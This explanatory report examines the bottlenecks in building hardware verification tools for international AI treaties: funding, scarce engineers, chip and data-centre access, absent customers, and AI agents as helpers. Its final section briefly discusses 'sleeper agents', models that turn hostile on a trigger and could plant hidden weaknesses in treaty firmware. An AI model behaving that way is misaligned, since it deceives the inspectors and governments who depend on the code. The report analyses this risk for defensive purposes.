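Pay alone won't solve the problem, because the work is unfamiliar even to experts. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists, and many of the computer security experts among them said that treaty verification differs from the threats they usually plan for. A security engineer can normally trust somebody, such as the chipmaker or the cloud company, but under a treaty all of them might be cheating together. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the research problems on their list were getting little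 or no work for this reason. A good engineer who joined the field would need time to learn to plan for this kind of collusion.

Fist and colleagues make the most direct claim about access, calling access to advanced AI hardware "a major bottleneck" to rapid prototyping. They support this with prices but give no examples of projects that stopped. Cankaya is more optimistic about early work, reporting that workshop participants thought small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts could come close to what a treaty would need. A network tap could use a programmable network card, which is easy to experiment with, or a chip that engineers configure for the purpose, which is harder to use but more secure. Amodo and Lucid have both obtained servers with advanced Nvidia chips, so small teams can get some hardware.

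A contributor to Tech Policy Press describes a team that was set up to evaluate AI models inside and alongside the leading companies but "had neither the funding nor the access" to do so. Evaluation is a separate field from verification, but a verification team that wanted to work inside the same companies could easily face both shortages.

### How long the tools should take

If the field had everything it needed, progress would still take time. Scher and Thiergart estimated how long in their report for MIRI, dated November 2024. Their figures cover designing and implementing each mechanism:

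| Mechanism | Estimated time | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips and their owners | Under 1 year | Getting owners to report |
| Network limits that isolate small groups of chips | 1 to 2 years | New ways of training across slow connections |
| Sensors for power use and network traffic | 1 to 3 years | Making enough of them |
| Location checks by timed signals | 2 to 4 years | Protecting the chip's secret key |
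| Chips that can only run finished models | 1 to 4 years | Making them bad enough at training |
| Re-running a sample of the work | 1 to 5 years | Protecting the operator's secrets |
| Data centre that both sides trust | 1 to 6 years | Ruling out hidden flaws in the hardware |
| Secure processor and case for each chip (flexHEG) | 2 to 5 years | Designing a processor and case that both sides trust |
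| Network limits built into new chips | 3 to 5 years | Replacing the existing chips |

The longest estimate, 2 to 15 years, is for chips that block the calculations specific to training. Scher and Thiergart think such chips may be impossible to make.

They assume as much political will as the United States had after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but worldwide. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the estimates. They also list power and traffic sensors twice in nearly the same words, first at one to three years and then at one to two, which suggests how rough the figures are.

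So the table shows how fast the work could go if governments removed most of the obstacles, and doesn't predict current progress. In August 2026, 21 months after the date on the MIRI report, Fist and colleagues wrote that most of the promising technologies had not become working prototypes. Some combination of money, people and access was missing, but the delay isn't enough to identify which.

Scher and Thiergart rate a mechanism's feasibility "medium", as with flexHEG or re-running, if it needs some new technology that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. If one such mechanism took the full 200 expert-years, the whole field of about 50 people would need four years to develop it, and Milton's 15 engineers would need more than 13. At $200,000 to $400,000 per person per year, the work would cost $40 million to $80 million, or 5 to 24 years of the known grants at their recent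 rate. The true requirement could be much smaller, since 200 is a ceiling. Still, the field probably cannot develop several of these mechanisms at once with its present staff and grants.

### One device from design to data centre

Baker and colleagues recommend first developing and piloting a tool, then having world-class attackers try to defeat it, and then manufacturing and adopting it. They want the later stages to wait because the organisations needed for them, such as intelligence agencies, have little time and shouldn't spend it on half-finished designs.

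The flexHEG device is a good example of how this would work. In the version that could arrive soonest, engineers add the secure processor and its case to an existing AI chip. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years for development and about another year to mass-produce the device and fit it to existing chips. (The two to five years in the table is for the general design.)

#### Development

The device has a case, a processor, a mechanism that disables the chip after a break-in, a link that lets the processor control the chip, a way to update the rules, and private communication between devices. More money would help a lot. A funder could pay separate teams to work on different parts at the same time, or back two rival designs in case one fails. It could also buy more chips to break. However, some steps have to happen in order, because nobody can test whether the case protects the processor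 until both exist.

#### Pilots

Money can buy the server or rack that a pilot needs, but a pilot also needs realistic workloads to monitor, and the most realistic ones belong to AI companies. An operator might reasonably refuse to install an experimental device that can disable chips in a data centre that serves paying customers. Baker and colleagues suggest voluntary commitments by companies and joint projects with government AI institutes as ways around this.

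#### Red teaming

A funder can pay several groups of commercial hackers to attack the device at once, but can't hire an intelligence agency, and Milton thinks the job needs skills at the level of a nation state. Repairs also take time, because each time the attackers find a serious flaw, the engineers have to change the design and let them try again.

Some of the work of testing designs by attacking them is cheap and could start immediately. Fist and colleagues suggest that experts analyze a design on paper for possible attacks, as well as having hackers test a prototype, because the hackers probably won't discover that someone could blackmail an employee or plant a weakness at the factory.

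#### Manufacture and fitting

Factories could produce the secure processor more quickly than a leading AI chip because it can be much simpler, and more money would pay for more production lines. But there are now far more chips to fit. Scher and Thiergart put the number of high-performance AI chips in the world in the low millions, while Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although the two may define the chips differently. With eight chips in each server and one case per server, 20.2 million chips would need about 2.5 million cases. Finishing in a year would take nearly 7,000 installations a day.

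The installers would also need to find every chip and get access to it. Scher and Thiergart expect the search to rely on owners' reports, intelligence and whistleblowers, and they consider this less reliable than adding the device to new chips as they leave the factory. More money would pay for more installers, but governments would have to make owners let them in.

Even if generous funding halved the development time, it would shorten the whole schedule by only 6 to 12 months, from two or three years to between one and a half and two. If governments then took a year to agree on who may enter which data centres, that would cancel the gain. Early investment would still be worthwhile, because a finished and tested device could go into production as soon as governments agreed.

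### How much of "access" is money

Fist and colleagues give prices ranging from hundreds of thousands of dollars for a server to tens of millions for a prototyping cluster, which are very high for a field this small. A $3 million rack would have used almost three-quarters of the 2024 flexHEG round and cost more than twice Amodo's grant. A $20 million cluster would cost more than four times the known grants for that year and match Milton's upper estimate of everything the field has ever spent.

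Access to servers and racks is mostly a matter of money, since anyone with enough of it can buy them, at least in a country that can import them. A company that lends a testbed a $3 million rack saves the researchers $3 million. Such loans matter because, as Fist and colleagues write, much of the work needs equipment that a university laboratory cannot afford.

Renting computing time is cheaper than buying equipment, but it doesn't give researchers the physical access that much of the work requires. They may also have to destroy equipment, which makes it harder to borrow.

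Other kinds of access depend on someone's permission:

| What researchers need | Would money be enough? | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, racks and a prototyping cluster | Yes, where export rules allow | The seller |
| Firmware documentation | Perhaps, under a confidentiality contract | The chipmaker |
| Installing devices in a working AI data centre | Only if the owner is willing | The owner, and perhaps its customers |
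| Design files for a leading AI chip | Probably not | The chipmaker, and perhaps its government |
| A say over keys and firmware signing | No | The chipmaker |
| An attack by an intelligence agency | No | A government |

Data centre owners can grant or refuse entry much as governments did at nuclear test sites. Chip designs and keys are less familiar obstacles.

#### Chip designs

Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could check a finished chip against its design files. Technicians strip a sample chip one layer at a time, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and compare the images with the files. This is slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but technicians can take a different layer from each of many copies of the chip and photograph them all at once.

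A rich funder could therefore make the scanning much faster, but the technicians would still need the chipmaker's secret files. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may harm the company less than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips, though this is unlikely to reassure a chipmaker.

#### Keys and firmware

Baker and colleagues think inspectors would need a way to revoke a chipmaker's keys, because the chipmaker could sign dishonest firmware. Key revocation is common in cryptographic systems, but the chipmaker would have to agree to give up some control over its own products, and export customers would want to know who else could lock them out. More research funding would not settle these issues.

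#### Designs that need less permission

Network taps and power meters avoid some of these obstacles because they sit outside the chip. The verifier can buy its own equipment from suppliers it trusts, and run the same calculation on machines from several suppliers so that a hidden flaw in one shows up as a mismatch. The work is then limited by money and engineering rather than permission.

A small team can build a prototype network tap without waiting for Nvidia. However, Baker and colleagues note that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. The data centre's owner also still has to let the equipment in.

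### Work without a customer

A fourth possible constraint is that nobody has commissioned the verification tools. Amodo has asked companies and governments which claims matter most. Until they answer, an engineer who guesses wrong may spend two years on something no treaty requires.

Network limits keep groups of, say, 128 chips from exchanging much data with other groups, which makes large training runs impractical but leaves enough capacity to answer customers in text. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising ways to check that a data centre does no large-scale training. But the limits might also rule out services that send a lot of images or video. If a government wanted to allow some training and check that the training followed agreed rules, it would need recomputation instead. Network limits and recomputation require different equipment and partly different skills.

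Location checks show that verification work can move quickly when there is a customer. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* describes broad support in Congress for export controls, including the Chip Security Act. Nvidia had optional location software by December 2025 and has since made it compulsory for some foreign buyers.

Scher and Thiergart had expected location checks to take two to four years, but they meant a system that could withstand a hostile state, and Nvidia's is much weaker. Nvidia also had the money, the engineers and the keys from the start. It is hard to tell how much of the speed came from political demand, but the demand certainly gave the company a reason to use them.

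Milton argues verification suffers from a "first-mover problem" and the bystander effect, because many people want the tools but each waits for somebody else to pay for them. He says Anthropic and OpenAI have both expressed interest, but that is still far from placing an order. Fist and colleagues think verification is too far from a commercial product for industry to develop alone.

There are good reasons to doubt that the lack of a customer is holding the field back today. Engineers can build a better power sensor, network tap or tamper-resistant case before anyone drafts a treaty. ARPA began Vela almost four years before the test ban treaty. Governments may also be unable to say what they want until someone shows them what is possible, and an early customer might ask for something that can't be verified. For example, one of the mock agreements that Fist and colleagues consider would allow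 reinforcement learning, a kind of training, only if its aim was to make a model better aligned. They warn that this may be impossible to verify even in principle.

A finished tool might not create its own demand either. Participants at the Berkeley workshop disagreed on how much a reliable verification system would change political leaders' minds. Some thought it would remove the main excuse for racing ahead, while others expected governments to keep racing in the belief that the rewards outweighed the risks.

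A customer's main benefit would probably be the help it could provide beyond funding. A government that wanted to verify a particular claim could pay for the work, have its intelligence agencies test the system by attacking it, and press companies to open their data centres. A philanthropist's donation only pays for the work. The lack of a customer therefore matters little for a laboratory prototype but a lot for a pilot in a working data centre.

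### AI agents as engineers

If talent is scarce, AI agents might supply some of it. The evidence has become much stronger in 2026. Fist and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% over a similar period of five to seven days. In another long-running Anthropic experiment, the company's models now do much better than people at speeding up the training of an AI model within a fixed time.

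Much verification work resembles these tasks. Agents could write software to analyse traffic from a network tap, adapt programs to give identical results when an inspector re-runs them, or predict how much power a given job should use. They could also test sensors by disguising thousands of training runs as inference to see which ones the sensors miss. Each task has a clear measure of success, so a small human team could set the goal and let the agents search for solutions.

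AI may be best suited to producing formal proofs of the software on a treaty device. Baker and colleagues describe such proofs as labour-intensive but think AI could make them cheaper. The contributor to Tech Policy Press reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and that anyone can check the proofs by computer in minutes. This suits rivals well, because a Chinese inspector could verify an American model's proof with an independent checker, without having to trust the model.

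Proofs still require people to do the difficult work of specifying correctly what the software should do, and a proof about a program does not rule out flaws in the chip that runs it. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* is sceptical of replacing people with AI in this area, and advises against paying a few companies to have AI systems mass-produce proven versions of popular software. The essay calls for better tools and for people around the world to apply them to systems that matter. That advice concerns cybersecurity, not treaties, but a verification funder could make the same mistake.

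Anthropic's results also come from its own tests of its own models, and the comparison with 97% involved only two people. Fist and colleagues find the evidence on research judgement less clear than that on software engineering, and warn that progress on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to messier ones. Whether a spy could get past a tamper-resistant case is a messy question, and a wrong answer might not come to light for years.

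Much of the work is physical. An AI agent can design a circuit, but someone has to solder it, put it into a server and check whether it overheats. Suppose development takes 24 months, half of it spent on software. If agents did the software work four times as fast, development would take 15 months, and speeding up software further could not bring it below 12. Factories would still need a year to make and fit the devices.

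Verification also has a particular problem with trust. Fist and colleagues discuss "sleeper agents", AI models that behave normally until a trigger turns them hostile. If an American model wrote the firmware for a treaty device, Chinese experts would have to consider whether it had hidden a weakness in the code, and American experts would have the same worry about a Chinese model. Proofs would help where available. Elsewhere, both sides would have to review the code by hand or have several unrelated models check it, which would use up some of the time saved by using AI.

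Agents would help cheats as well as inspectors. A state could use them to look for flaws in a tap or to make training look like inference. Scher and Thiergart think it may be very difficult to build mechanisms that withstand highly capable AI adversaries. So the progress that eases the shortage of engineers could also raise the standard their tools have to meet.

If agents do produce more designs, teams will need more servers to test them on and more skilled attackers to break them. The shortage of software engineers would then matter less and the shortage of hardware more. A laboratory that went from one new tap design a year to ten would soon have a queue for its only rack. Money could shorten that queue, but it could not make a data centre owner willing to try out ten devices.
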